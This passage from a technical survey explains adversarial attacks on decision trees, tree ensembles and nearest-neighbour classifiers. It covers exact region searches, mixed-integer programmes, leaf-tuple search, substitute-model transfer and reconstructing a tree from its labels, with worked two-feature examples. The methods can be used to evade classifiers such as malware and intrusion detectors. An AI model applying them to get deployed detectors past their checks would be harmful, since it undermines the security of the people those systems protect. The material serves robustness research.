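Xiao and colleagues say they used the same models as the 2018 experiment, and their starting figure for HIGGS agrees with the earlier 0.1704. But their starting and improved figures for MNIST are both well above the earlier 0.5505, so the relative gains are more trustworthy than the absolute distances on MNIST.

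They also report that the pool helps more on trees than on neural networks, because trees have more local minima. Their figures support this only in part. The gain on trees was larger than the 15% on the MNIST network, but on a CIFAR-10 network the average distance fell about 29%, from 0.14 to 0.10. The network results also used Sign-OPT instead of OPT as the starting attack.

### What the convergence guarantees assume

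These attacks are mathematically guaranteed only to reach a stationary point, where turning slightly in any direction brings no first-order improvement. The direction straight up from P is such a point. An attacker could therefore end up far from the minimal perturbation even if every assumption held.

For the OPT attack, Cheng and colleagues assume that g has a Lipschitz-continuous gradient, meaning that the slope of g changes at a limited rate. The attack then needs a number of rounds at most proportional to d/s² to bring the average squared slope down to s², where d is the number of features. A weaker result allows g to have kinks, as long as g itself changes at a limited rate. Trees violate both conditions because their g can jump.

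The guarantee for Sign-OPT assumes the same smoothness, a limit on the slope of g, and well-behaved noise in the gradient estimates. It bounds the expected slope after T rounds, with Q queries per estimate, by a constant times

√d/√T + d/√Q.

Only the first term shrinks as the attack continues. With the 784 features of an MNIST digit and Q = 200, the second term is about 55 times the constant, so the bound gives little information about the attack as Cheng and colleagues ran it.

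Chen and colleagues prove convergence for a version of HopSkipJump that uses the true gradient of the target's scores, which a label-only attacker doesn't have. They assume two classes whose score difference is twice differentiable and has a gradient bounded away from zero along the boundary. A decision tree's scores are piecewise constant, so their difference meets neither condition. The proof also requires step sizes that shrink faster than the 1/√t rule used in practice.

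Chen and colleagues say that their attack works on non-differentiable classifiers. It does run on a decision tree and return an adversarial example, but that example can be far from the closest one.

Real neural networks don't fully meet these conditions either. Many use piecewise-linear units, so they aren't twice differentiable. Even for a smooth network, g can jump where a ray only just touches a region with another label, because a slight turn makes the ray miss that region.

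## How do region-based attacks find the nearest input with another label?

The boundary-based attacks of the previous section could get stuck 0.40 away from the point P, although a change of 0.02 was enough to change the label, because they search only near their current position. An attacker who can read the tree can instead list its regions, measure the distance from P to each one with a different label, and pick the closest.

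### One label per region

Yang and colleagues observed that decision trees, random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers all divide the input space into convex regions and give every point in a region the same label. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. These regions also have flat sides, so a list of linear inequalities can describe each one.

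Yang and colleagues call a classifier (s, m)-decomposable if the input space can be divided into s such regions, each defined by at most m inequalities and containing only points with the same label. The two-feature tree has four leaves and applies two tests on the way to each, so it is (4, 2)-decomposable. Its bottom-right leaf, for example, is the set of points with x1 > 0.5 and x2 ≤ 0.4. A tree with L leaves and depth D is (L, D)-decomposable.

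The regions of a nearest-neighbour classifier are less obvious. If it copies the label of the single closest training point, the region of training point a contains every z that is at least as close to a as to any other training point b:

‖z − a‖² ≤ ‖z − b‖².

An input z is at least as close to training point a as to training point b when ‖z − a‖² ≤ ‖z − b‖². The ‖z‖² terms cancel, which leaves the linear inequality 2(b − a)·z ≤ ‖b‖² − ‖a‖². When k = 1, n training points give n regions, each defined by n − 1 of these inequalities. A classifier that consults k neighbours can have one region for every set of k training points, so 1,000 training points give 1,000 regions when k = 1 but up to 166,167,000 when k = 3.

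### Searching every region

Let P1, …, Ps be the regions and y1, …, ys their labels. The exact region-based attack on an input x solves a minimisation inside a minimisation:

min over all i with yi ≠ f(x) of [ min over z in Pi of ‖z − x‖ ].

The inner step finds the closest point of one region, and the outer step compares the results across all regions with a different label.

For an ordinary decision tree, the inner step needs almost no computation, because each region is a box that allows an interval of values for each feature. If x already lies in a feature's interval, that feature needs no change. Otherwise it has to move to the nearer end. The ℓ∞ distance to the box is the largest of these moves. The two-feature tree has two boxes labelled B, and the attack compares them for P = (0.48, 0.30) and Q = (0.10, 0.65):

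| Box labelled B | Moves from P in x1, x2 | Distance from P | Moves from Q in x1, x2 | Distance from Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 ≤ 0.5, x2 > 0.7 | 0, 0.40 | 0.40 | 0, 0.05 | 0.05 |
| x1 > 0.5, x2 ≤ 0.4 | 0.02, 0 | 0.02 | 0.40, 0.25 | 0.40 |

The minimal perturbation is therefore 0.02 for P and 0.05 for Q. The actual change must be slightly larger in each case, because the tree still outputs A when x1 is exactly 0.5.

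Regions with slanted sides, such as those of nearest-neighbour classifiers, need a solver. For the ℓ∞ norm, the inner step is a linear programme, which minimises a linear quantity under linear constraints:

minimise t, subject to z in Pi and −t ≤ zj − xj ≤ t for every feature j.

This linear programme has d + 1 variables and m + 2d inequalities, and standard software solves it quickly. The ℓ1 norm also gives a linear programme, while the ℓ2 norm gives a quadratic one.

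To see that the attack is optimal, let x̃ be the closest input to x whose label differs from f(x). The regions cover the whole space, so x̃ lies in one of them. The attack searches that region because its label is different, and finds a point at least as close as x̃. No candidate can be closer than x̃, because every candidate also has a label other than f(x). The attack therefore returns the exact robustness radius, which proves that no smaller change to x would change its label.

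An attacker who wants a particular wrong class can run the same search over only the regions with that label. The running time is the number of regions, s, multiplied by a polynomial in m and d, so s determines whether the attack is practical. The attack is fast for a single decision tree and for a one-nearest-neighbour classifier.

### The 2016 leaf search

Papernot and colleagues had already proposed an attack on single decision trees in their 2016 transfer study, and believed it to be the first. It works upwards from the leaf that the input reaches:

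1. Go to the leaf's parent and look at the other side of that test.
2. Take a leaf there. If it has a different class, change the input to satisfy the conditions on the path to it, and stop.
3. Otherwise, go up one more level and repeat.

The paper's pseudocode can't run as printed, because its loop keeps checking the class of an input that doesn't change until after the loop ends. The steps above follow the paper's description, in which the attack looks for a nearby leaf of a different class.

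For P, the parent node tests whether x2 ≤ 0.7, and the leaf on the other side of that test is B. The attack raises x2 from 0.30 to 0.70, a change of 0.40 when 0.02 would have been enough. From Q, it picks the same leaf and needs a change of only 0.05, which happens to be the smallest possible.

The search measures how close two leaves are by the number of branches between them, which can be very different from the distance between their boxes. The box nearest to P is on the other side of the root, but the search does not reach it because it stops at the first leaf with a different class.

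Papernot and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm doesn't explicitly minimise the perturbation, but report that in practice it changes only a tiny proportion of the features. That proportion is a poor guide to the size of each change. For example, both ways of turning P into a B alter a single feature.

### Why many trees are harder than one

In an ensemble of T trees, every input reaches one leaf in each tree, and the classifier adds up those leaves' scores. A region is therefore the overlap of T boxes, one from each tree. If each tree has L leaves and depth D, there are up to L^T combinations of leaves, each defined by at most DT inequalities. For 100 trees with 32 leaves each, that is up to 32^100, or about 3 × 10^150, combinations.

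Many of these combinations are empty because their leaves don't overlap. For example, a leaf that requires x1 ≤ 0.3 does not overlap with one that requires x1 > 0.5. Yang and colleagues found that most combinations were empty in forests trained on real data, and they call searching them all wasteful.

With few features, the actual number of regions is manageable. If all the trees test the same two features, with 500 distinct thresholds on each, they divide the plane into at most 501 × 501 = 251,001 cells, however many trees there are. With 784 features, even one threshold per feature allows 2^784 cells.

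Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) proved in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* that finding the nearest input with another label is hard in the worst case for tree ensembles. An attack that was fast on every tree ensemble could also quickly solve 3-SAT, the standard hard problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "u or not v or w".

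The construction has one tree for each of the m clauses. A feature above 0.5 stands for a true variable. Each tree tests the three variables in its clause and returns 1 if the clause holds and −m if it fails. If all the clauses hold, the outputs sum to m. If even one fails, the sum is at most (m − 1) − m = −1. An input with a positive sum therefore exists exactly when some choice of values satisfies every clause.

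Finding any input with a positive total is thus NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give fast methods for many other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. A real attacker usually has an input of the other class already, but finding a nearby one can still be just as hard. Suppose we add a test to each tree that returns 1 whenever an extra feature exceeds 10. An input with a positive total is now easy to find. But if the attacker starts with the extra feature at 0 and all the others at 0.5, deciding whether any input within an ℓ∞ distance of 1 has a positive total is still 3-SAT.

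This result concerns worst-case ensembles, and Kantchelian and colleagues point out that those produced by ordinary training may be easier. Some restricted types are easier. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* cites work showing that a polynomial-time algorithm can compute the exact robustness of boosted stumps, which are trees with a single test.

### Letting a solver search the combinations

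Kantchelian and colleagues find the exact answer without listing every combination of leaves. They write the attack as a mixed-integer linear programme, a linear programme in which some variables must be whole numbers.

The two-feature tree shows how it works. Number its leaves from 1 to 4 in the order x2 ≤ 0.7 and x2 > 0.7 on the left of the root, then x2 ≤ 0.4 and x2 > 0.4 on the right. Leaves 1 and 4 have label A and a score of −1, while leaves 2 and 3 have label B and a score of +1. The programme uses three sets of variables:

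- p1, p2 and p3 record the answers to the tests x1 ≤ 0.5, x2 ≤ 0.7 and x2 ≤ 0.4, with 1 for yes and 0 for no.
- l1 to l4 record which leaf the altered input reaches.
- b is the size of the perturbation, which the solver minimises.

For the input P, the constraints are as follows:

| Purpose | Constraint |
|---|---|
| If x2 ≤ 0.4, then x2 ≤ 0.7 too | p3 ≤ p2 |
| The input reaches exactly one leaf | l1 + l2 + l3 + l4 = 1 |
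| The leaf agrees with the root's test | l1 + l2 = p1 |
| The leaf agrees with the test on the left | l1 ≤ p2 ≤ 1 − l2 |
| The leaf agrees with the test on the right | l3 ≤ p3 ≤ 1 − l4 |
| The label becomes B | −l1 + l2 + l3 − l4 ≥ 0 |
| The change in x1 is at most b | 0.02·(1 − p1) ≤ b |
| The change in x2 is at most b | 0.40 − 0.30·p2 − 0.10·p3 ≤ b |

The last constraint works because the required change in x2 depends only on which interval x2 ends up in. P already has x2 ≤ 0.4, so the change is 0 if p2 = p3 = 1. Moving x2 above 0.4 requires a change of 0.10, and moving it above 0.7 requires a change of 0.40.

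If the solver picks leaf 2, p2 must be 0, so p3 is also 0 and b is at least 0.40. If it picks leaf 3, p1 = 0 and p2 = p3 = 1, so b can be as low as 0.02. The solver returns 0.02, the same value as the exact region search.

Each additional tree adds leaf variables and constraints to the programme, and its leaf scores are included in the sum that decides the label. Trees that use the same test share a variable for it, and the ordering constraints link different thresholds on the same feature. The shared variables and ordering constraints together rule out combinations of leaves that don't overlap. The programme grows only in proportion to the size of the ensemble.

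The time needed to solve it can grow much faster. The solver uses branch and bound, which fixes some of the yes-or-no variables, lets the others take fractional values, and solves the resulting linear programme. This gives a lower bound on b for all the combinations that remain. If the bound is worse than the best example found so far, the solver can discard all those combinations. When the bounds are loose, it discards few of them. On one ensemble of 1,000 trees that Kantchelian and colleagues had trained to resist attack, the solver was still running after a day on a six-core machine.

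*Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) notes that the formulation can minimise any linear objective, and that no adversarial example exists if the solver reports the programme infeasible. An attacker can also add constraints that keep the altered input valid. For example, if exactly one of K yes-or-no features must be on, such as those encoding a file's type, a single equation enforces this.

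Researchers can also use the exact programme to check whether a classifier only looks robust because the attack was weak. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) does this for a random forest and a boosted-tree model that detect network intrusions. The SimBA attack rarely fooled them, but it tried only the two ends of each feature's permitted interval, so it could have missed regions between the trees' thresholds where the label differs. The mixed-integer programme confirmed that both models were robust to the permitted changes.

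*Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) lists several later methods that are exact or nearly exact, including one that scales to 800 trees by combining mixed-integer programming with a solver for logical formulas. Another method searches a graph in which each leaf is a node and a line joins two leaves from different trees if their boxes overlap. If every pair in a set of boxes overlaps, all of them share at least one point, so a region is a set of leaves, one from each tree, that are all joined to one another. Stopping the search early gives a distance within which no adversarial example exists. An attack finds an adversarial example at some distance, so the minimal perturbation lies between these two distances.

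Kantchelian and colleagues also give a fast approximation for attackers who want to change as few features as possible. It repeatedly makes the single-feature change that moves the score furthest towards the other class, until the label flips. It does not account for how far each feature moves. From P, raising x1 by 0.02 and raising x2 by 0.40 both reach a leaf with the same score, so the method does not favour the smaller change.

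### Searching only near training data

Yang and colleagues approximate their exact attack by searching a few regions that are likely to be close. Every training point lies in some region, so training points of another class near x suggest where to look. The approximate region-based attack has four steps:

1. Find the s′ training points closest to x whose training labels differ from f(x).
2. Find the region that contains each of them. For an ensemble, run the point through every tree and take the overlap of the leaves it reaches.
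3. Find the point of each region closest to x.
4. Return the closest of these.

Yang and colleagues set s′ to 50 for classifiers with three neighbours and to 100 for random forests, so the attack solves at most 100 small problems per input, no matter how many regions there are.

Suppose the two-feature tree's training data includes two points of class B, (0.45, 0.75) and (0.95, 0.10). Their ℓ∞ distances from P are 0.45 and 0.47. With s′ = 1, the attack searches only the top-left box, which contains the closer point, and returns a distance of 0.40. With s′ = 2, it also searches the bottom-right box, which is closer to P even though its training point is farther away, and finds the exact answer, 0.02.

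For a single tree, a large enough s′ always gives the exact answer, because every leaf labelled B contains at least one training point of class B. This doesn't hold for ensembles, which usually have far more regions than there are training points. The closest region labelled B may contain no training point, in which case no value of s′ will find it.

Each tree added to an ensemble contributes more thresholds, so the box around a training point shrinks. The point closest to x in a tiny box is hardly closer than the training point itself, so on a large ensemble the attack may do little more than replace x with a real example of another class.

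The attack searches regions that each contain a training point whose label differs from f(x). Yang and colleagues argue that it therefore always returns a valid adversarial example, but classifiers misclassify some of their training points. If x is labelled A and the forest also labels a nearby B point as A, that point's whole region is labelled A, and moving x there doesn't change its label. An attacker can avoid this by checking the classifier's label for each region before searching it.

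### Changing one tree's leaf at a time

Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, who wrote *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, start from an adversarial example and improve it step by step, as a boundary-based attack does. But their steps go from one region to another. They describe a region by its leaf tuple, the list of leaves that its points reach, with one entry per tree. Two regions are neighbours if their tuples differ in exactly one tree. The attack works like this:

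1. Add random noise to the original input until the label changes, then use binary search to move back towards the original while keeping the label wrong.
2. Record the leaf tuple, and find the point of its box closest to the original.
3. Find the trees whose current leaf has an edge at that point. Only these trees prevent the point from moving closer.
4. For each of these trees, set its current leaf aside and take the overlap of the other trees' boxes. List the tree's other leaves that overlap this box. Each gives a neighbouring region that isn't empty.
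5. Among the neighbours with a wrong label, move to the one closest to the original. If none is closer than the current region, stop. Otherwise, return to step 3.

To see how this avoids the trap described earlier, combine the two-feature tree with another tree that returns +0.5 if x2 ≤ 0.2 and −0.5 otherwise. The ensemble answers B if the total is positive. Suppose the attack on P has reached the top-left box, where the closest point to P is (0.48, 0.70), at a distance of 0.40. Only the two-feature tree has an edge there. The other tree requires x2 > 0.2, which still allows all three of the remaining leaves:

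| New leaf in the two-feature tree | Total score | Label | Distance from P |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 ≤ 0.5, x2 ≤ 0.7 | −1.5 | A | 0 |
| x1 > 0.5, x2 ≤ 0.4 | +0.5 | B | 0.02 |
| x1 > 0.5, x2 > 0.4 | −1.5 | A | 0.10 |

The attack jumps to the second of these, which reduces the distance from 0.40 to 0.02. No closer neighbour has label B, so the attack stops there with the exact answer.

An attack that moved one feature at a time across the nearest threshold would have failed, because from (0.48, 0.70), lowering x2 leads into one A box and raising x1 leads into the other. A leaf's box can depend on several features, so the jump changes both x1 and x2 at once.

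Each step takes little computation because the attacker updates the total score by subtracting the old leaf's score and adding the new one's. On boosted trees trained on MNIST, with 400 trees involved in each attack, Zhang and colleagues counted an average of about 368 neighbours per step. They say checking these takes about as much computation as running the full model once. The attack stopped after about 159 steps on average.

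### Where the leaf-tuple attack gets stuck

The attack can still miss the closest region if getting there requires several trees to change at once. Suppose an ensemble has one feature and three trees with one test each, and the original input is 0.20:

| Value of the feature | Tree with threshold 0.30 | Tree with threshold 0.50 | Tree with threshold 0.51 | Total | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
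| Up to 0.30 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | A |
| 0.30 to 0.50 | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | B |
| 0.50 to 0.51 | +1 | −2 | 0 | −1 | A |
| Above 0.51 | +1 | −2 | +2 | +1 | B |

The closest input with label B is just above 0.30, at a distance of 0.10. An attack that has reached 0.51 from above is at a distance of 0.31. It stops there because its only neighbouring region, the thin strip between 0.50 and 0.51, has label A. To reach the closer region with label B, it would have to change the trees with thresholds 0.50 and 0.51 together.

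Zhang and colleagues prove that the final region is better than some combinations the attack never tried. Every neighbour closer to the original input than the final region must restore the original label, or the attack would have moved there. Each of these single changes therefore pushes the score back past the decision threshold. Because scores add up, making several of the changes together pushes it back even further, so no combination of the leaves in these neighbours can give a closer adversarial example. The proof doesn't help in the example above because the leaf for values up to 0.50 doesn't overlap the leaf for values above 0.51, so it belongs to no neighbour of the final region.

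Trees often share a threshold, especially on image data, where pixels take only 256 values. Crossing a shared threshold changes several leaves at once, so the region on the other side would not count as a neighbour under the strict definition. Zhang and colleagues therefore allow several trees to change together if the same threshold causes all the changes. They also run the attack from 20 random starting points, and when it stops they try up to 300 small random jumps to find a better region.

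Without those jumps, the attack's results on boosted trees trained on HIGGS differed from the exact answer in a median of 23 of the 300 trees. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the attack would probably reach the exact answer for half of the inputs if it could change eight trees at once.

### What the attacker has to know

All these attacks read the model's internal structure:

| Attack | Suitable targets | Access needed | What the result shows |
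|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 leaf search | One tree | The tree | A change that works, possibly far from minimal |
| Exact region-based | One tree, or one nearest neighbour | The full model | The minimal perturbation |
| Mixed-integer programme | Tree ensembles | The full model | The minimal perturbation, if the solver finishes |
| Approximate region-based | Forests, or several nearest neighbours | The full model and training data | An upper bound on the minimum |
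| Leaf-tuple | Tree ensembles | The full model | An upper bound on the minimum |

A nearest-neighbour classifier works by comparing inputs with its training data, so the full model includes that data. For a forest, the approximate region-based attack needs the training data in addition to the model. An attacker without this data could probably use other inputs that the forest labels differently from x, since every input lies in some region, but their regions might be further from x.

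No attack can find a smaller change than an exact region-based attack does, and this includes attacks that can only query the target. An approximate region-based attack can miss the smallest change, so an attacker who sees only labels may find a smaller one. On some of the random forests that Yang and colleagues tested, a boundary-based attack found smaller changes than the approximate region-based attack.

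An outsider with label-only access can't run any of the attacks in the table on the target directly. They would first have to reconstruct the trees from the target's answers. If the reconstruction were exact, they could then compute the minimal perturbation for any input without querying the target again.

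## How well do substitutes work against decision trees and other models without gradients?

Smooth substitutes imitate decision trees badly, but in the 2016 transfer study, the decision tree was the easiest of the five classifier types to fool with examples made on other models. These results come from different experiments, and neither measures how well a substitute trained on queries works against a tree.

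### Two results that seem to conflict

The table shows the percentage of MNIST test images that Papernot and colleagues' substitutes labeled the same way as a decision tree did.

| Substitute | Plain augmentation | Alternating step | Both refinements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 62.75 | 61.10 | 48.62 |
| Logistic regression | 38.44 | 34.14 | 41.93 |

The same neural network substitutes matched the other four kinds of target on 77% to 89% of images. Alternating the step had helped against all four, but it slightly lowered both match rates here.

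Papernot and colleagues suggest that the tree is hard to match because its output is discontinuous, but that can't be the whole reason. A nearest-neighbour classifier's output is also discontinuous, and the neural networks matched one on 82% to 86% of images. The tree's own mistakes may account for part of the gap. A substitute that read every digit correctly would still disagree with the tree wherever the tree was wrong, and Oliynyk and colleagues found that substitutes copy a target's mistakes much less well than its correct answers.

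In the transfer experiment, the decision tree misclassified between 47.20% and 89.29% of the altered digits, depending on which model was used to make them. That range may include digits made using the tree itself. The tree misclassified 87.42% of the digits made using the logistic regression.

Papernot and colleagues trained the models that produced these examples on the tree's own 50,000 training images, without any queries, so these models were not the substitutes in the table. They did not attack a tree with a substitute trained on the tree's answers in either of their papers. They say in the 2017 paper that the attack generalises to decision trees, but their evidence is the match rates.

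The transfer experiment also lacks a comparison with random noise. Most of the examples used ε = 0.25, and a tree may react to much smaller changes, as the 0.002 threshold in Demontis and colleagues' forests showed. Shifting every pixel by 0.25 in a random direction might therefore fool a tree quite often. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the 87.42% depends on what the logistic regression had learned.

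### A linear substitute for the small tree

The two-feature tree shows how a poor copy can still produce some successful attacks. Suppose the attacker queries points spread evenly over the unit square, records 1 for each B and 0 for each A, and fits a linear model by least squares. The result is

score for B = 0.32 + 0.15·x1 − 0.09·x2.

The slopes are small because the two B rectangles lie in opposite corners and their effects on the slopes largely cancel. B covers 30% of the left half of the square and 40% of the right half, so the score rises only slightly with x1. Its highest value, at (1, 0), is 0.47, which is below 0.5, so the substitute predicts A everywhere. It therefore matches the tree only on the 65% of the square that the tree labels A.

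The attacker can learn from the substitute's slopes to raise x1 and lower x2, even if the substitute always gives the same answer. The table shows how far the attacker must move in that direction before the tree's label changes.

| Input | Change needed with the linear substitute | Minimal perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| P = (0.48, 0.30) | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Q = (0.10, 0.65) | 0.40 | 0.05 |

For P, the attack is as good as an exact region-based attack. For Q, it needs a change eight times as large as the minimum, because the nearest B rectangle is above Q and the substitute leads the attack downward. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so an attack that follows it moves P and Q in the same direction.

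The attacker also can't use the substitute to test an example before trying it on the target. The substitute still outputs A after each successful attack, so an attacker who kept only the examples that fooled the substitute would have none.

Two points may be unrepresentative, so consider every input that the tree labels A, with a budget of ε = 0.1 and each feature kept between 0 and 1:

| Attack | Share of A inputs that become B |
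|---|---|
| Step with random signs | 12.3% |
| Step from the linear substitute | 15.4% |
| Best possible change | 29.2% |

The substitute does better than chance, but random signs alone would have achieved most of its success. A real tree with hundreds of features could behave differently, but the example shows why a transfer rate on a tree means little without a noise baseline.

### Does a forest stop the attack?

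Before 2016, Šrndić and Laskov used a substitute to attack random forests and a support vector machine that detect malicious PDF files, an attack that Papernot and colleagues discuss. They trained the substitute on labelled data and exploited differences between what the classifier reads and what a PDF viewer displays, so their attack provides little evidence about classifiers without such differences.

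In *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks Using Random Forest*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained an ordinary neural network to classify images, then replaced its last few layers with a random forest trained on the output of the remaining layers. They proposed this as a defence because an attacker can't compute a gradient through the forest.

They then attacked both versions with the substitute method of Papernot and colleagues. For CIFAR-10, they started from 1,500 images and augmented the set five times. Each augmentation doubles the set, so this gives 48,000 labelled inputs. The table shows the percentage of altered images that each version misclassified.

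| Network and dataset | ε | Original network | With a random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 19.2 | 19.8 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 47.2 | 44.9 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 13.1 | 12.5 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 70.3 | 69.7 |
| Small network, MNIST | 0.4 | 45.7 | 43.1 |

The forest made almost no difference to the substitute attack, but it cut the success rate of ZOO, an attack that estimates the gradient from the target's scores, from 89.7% to 5.4% on AlexNet and from 98.9% to 0.9% on MNIST. The forest removed the target's gradient, which ZOO relies on. The substitute attack was largely unaffected because it uses only the substitute's gradient.

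Ding and colleagues also report much lower transfer rates, between 4.4% and 9.7%, for examples computed on the original network and sent to the version with a forest. The forest may not fully explain these low rates, because two features of the attack make transfer harder with or without a forest. Each example had to produce a chosen wrong class, and the attack changed the input only just enough to fool the original network.

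The experiment is a fair test of whether a missing gradient protects a classifier. It is a weaker test of ordinary forests, which take raw inputs, because this forest uses features computed by a neural network. An attack can disturb those features through the network's smooth layers. The CIFAR-10 substitutes were also poor, with accuracies of 40% to 46%.

### Forests and boosted trees on tabular data

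Tree ensembles are often used on tabular data, such as loan applications, where they still compete well with neural networks. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) tested how well attacks transfer to a random forest and to XGBoost, a widely used boosted-tree model, in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*.

Their attack takes gradient steps and then runs a genetic search, which repeatedly alters and recombines candidate inputs and keeps the best. Only the genetic search works on a tree ensemble. The attack also keeps the inputs valid, so a salary, for example, can't become negative. They made adversarial examples on seven neural networks and the two ensembles, then tried each model's examples on the others.

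The table shows the percentage of positive cases that each ensemble still classified correctly, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. "Best neural source" is the neural network whose examples lowered this percentage the most.

| Dataset and target | Unaltered | Examples from the other ensemble | Best neural source | Direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, random forest | 64.6 | 39.2 | 6.5 | 27.5 |
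| Credit, XGBoost | 67.9 | 42.1 | 10.2 | 10.3 |
| Phishing, random forest | 95.9 | 78.8 | 76.3 | 48.3 |
| Phishing, XGBoost | 97.4 | 63.0 | 46.6 | 16.3 |

On the credit data, a neural network was an excellent substitute. Its examples were far more effective against the random forest than the direct attack was, which is possible because the direct attack's genetic search is not exact. The 27.5% in the last column therefore overstates the forest's robustness. On the phishing data, the same approach was much less effective, especially against the forest.

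The "best neural source" column favours the attacker, because the source was chosen after the results were known. One network did best against both ensembles on the credit data, but two others did best on phishing. The worst choice on the credit data left XGBoost at 58.5%, only 9.4 points below its 67.9% on unaltered inputs. An attacker could find a good source by trying several on the target, but this would take some queries.

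The source models had also learned from the original datasets, not from the targets' answers. An outsider with only a few starting inputs, as in the 2016 study, might do worse. Large tests of trees against substitutes trained only on queries would settle this, but recent studies of boosted trees often use direct attacks. For example, *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) tests random forests and XGBoost with ZOO, HopSkipJump and Square Attack, a random search guided by the target's scores. On phishing data, XGBoost scored 0.372 for robustness to Square Attack and the random forest 0.769. Djilani and colleagues also found the forest harder to attack on phishing data, both directly and by transfer.

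### Smoothing the target

A substitute built like the target can find better directions than a general-purpose neural network. For nearest neighbours, the smoothed version that Papernot and colleagues used in 2016 does this. Instead of copying the label of the single closest training point, it lets every training point z vote with weight

e^(−‖x − z‖²/c).

Close points have by far the largest weights. The score for a class is its share of the total weight, and it changes smoothly with x, unlike the original classifier's output. The constant c, which was 1 in the 2016 study, sets how quickly the weights fall with distance.

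Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, tested whether such a substitute, which they call a kernel classifier, helps an attacker without access to the target's training data. They trained kernel and neural network substitutes on the target's labels, using two rounds of Jacobian-based augmentation, and generated adversarial examples on each with the fast gradient sign method. They used a synthetic dataset with two features, the MNIST digits 1 and 7, and measurements of abalones. Examples made on the kernel substitute were more effective against the nearest-neighbour classifier than those made on the neural network.

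On the digits, the kernel substitute matched the target on 99.3% of test images and the neural network substitute on 99.1%, even though one was a better substitute than the other. Most test images lie far from the boundaries between classes, so two substitutes can agree on nearly all of them and still give different directions for changing an image to fool the target.

The nearest-neighbour rule shows which direction matters. Let a be the closest training image of the input's own class and b the closest of the other class. The target's label changes once x is closer to b than to a. A change η alters the difference between the two squared distances, ‖x − b‖² − ‖x − a‖², by

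2η·(a − b).

If a pixel has the same value in a and b, changing it contributes nothing, because it moves x equally far from both images. In Wang and colleagues' examples, the neural network substitute spreads its change over many pixels, including some that are dark in both 1s and 7s. The kernel substitute adds something like the horizontal stroke of a 7 to a 1.

This difference follows from the mathematics. If only a and b have noticeable weight, the gradient of the kernel classifier's score for the other class points exactly from a to b. The attacker has their own queried inputs instead of the target's training data, so their a and b are only approximations. Wang and colleagues found that attacks were weaker without access to the target. They also note that changes as large as the ones they illustrate make the digits ambiguous even to people.

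We can smooth a decision tree in a similar way by making each test a matter of probability. In the two-feature tree, replace the test at the root with a probability r of going right, which rises gradually from 0 to 1 as x1 passes 0.5:

r = σ((x1 − 0.5)/T), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The width T controls how gradual the change is. In the same way, let u = σ((x2 − 0.7)/T) be the probability of reaching the B leaf from the left branch, and v = σ((0.4 − x2)/T) the probability of reaching the other B leaf from the right branch. The total probability of B is

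(1 − r)·u + r·v.

This soft tree has a gradient everywhere. With T = 0.1, it gives the following results:

| Input | Gradient of the score for B | Direction of the step | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (1.76, −0.79) | Right and down | 0.02 |
| Q | (−0.05, 2.30) | Left and up | 0.05 |

Both changes equal the minimal perturbation. Unlike the linear substitute, the soft tree has a different gradient at each input, so an attack using it can move P towards one B rectangle and Q towards the other. As T shrinks, the soft tree matches the original more closely, but its gradient away from the thresholds approaches zero.

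Someone who has the original tree gains little from smoothing it, because an exact region-based attack on a single tree is already fast. Smoothing is more useful for a large ensemble, where exact search can take too long. An attacker without access to the tree would have to estimate its thresholds from the target's outputs, and the soft tree would be only as good as those estimates.

### Using a tree as the substitute

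An outsider can also train an ordinary decision tree on the target's labels and run a region-based attack on that copy. The attack may fail on the target because it moves the input only just far enough to change the copy's prediction. Suppose the copy has learned the small tree's first threshold as 0.49 instead of 0.50. From P, the attack raises x1 to just over 0.49, and the real tree still outputs A. Moving an extra 0.02 past the copied threshold would solve the problem here, but it would make the perturbation larger.

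The 2016 study tested transfer between trees trained on different sets of 10,000 digits. Examples made on one tree fooled that tree much more often than they fooled the others. Papernot and colleagues suggest that the trees could be robust because they have no gradient. A simpler explanation is that the attack's leaf search changes only the few pixels tested on the path to a chosen leaf, and another tree may test different pixels. Changes that small could fail to transfer even between very similar trees.

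The tabular results have the same problem. In all four rows of the earlier table, examples from the other tree ensemble did less damage than those from the best neural source. But the genetic search that produced the tree examples also favors small changes, so they may have done less damage because they were changed less. Neither experiment shows that a tree is a worse substitute when the changes are equally large.

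A tree-based substitute can produce examples that work on very different models. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) compares a neural network, a logistic regression and the tree-based XGBoost as substitutes for language models that classify network traffic. Over eight tests, the average success rate was 50.1% with XGBoost and 50.5% with the logistic regression. Because the targets weren't trees, these results don't show whether a tree is the better substitute for another tree.

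### Reconstructing the tree from its answers

The most ambitious option is to recover the target's thresholds. According to Papernot and colleagues, a 2016 attack by Tramèr and colleagues recovered the parameters of classifiers hosted by Amazon and BigML by combining partial knowledge of the models with equation solving.

Labels alone are enough to reconstruct the two-feature tree. The attacker changes one feature at a time and uses binary search wherever the two ends of a line have different labels:

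1. Keep x2 at 0.30 and search from P = (0.48, 0.30), labelled A, to (1, 0.30), labelled B. The label changes at x1 = 0.5.
2. Keep x1 at 0.48 and search from P to (0.48, 1), labelled B. The label changes at x2 = 0.7.
3. Keep x1 at 1 and search from (1, 0.30), labelled B, to (1, 1), labelled A. The label changes at x2 = 0.4.
4. The three thresholds divide the square into six cells. Query one point in each.

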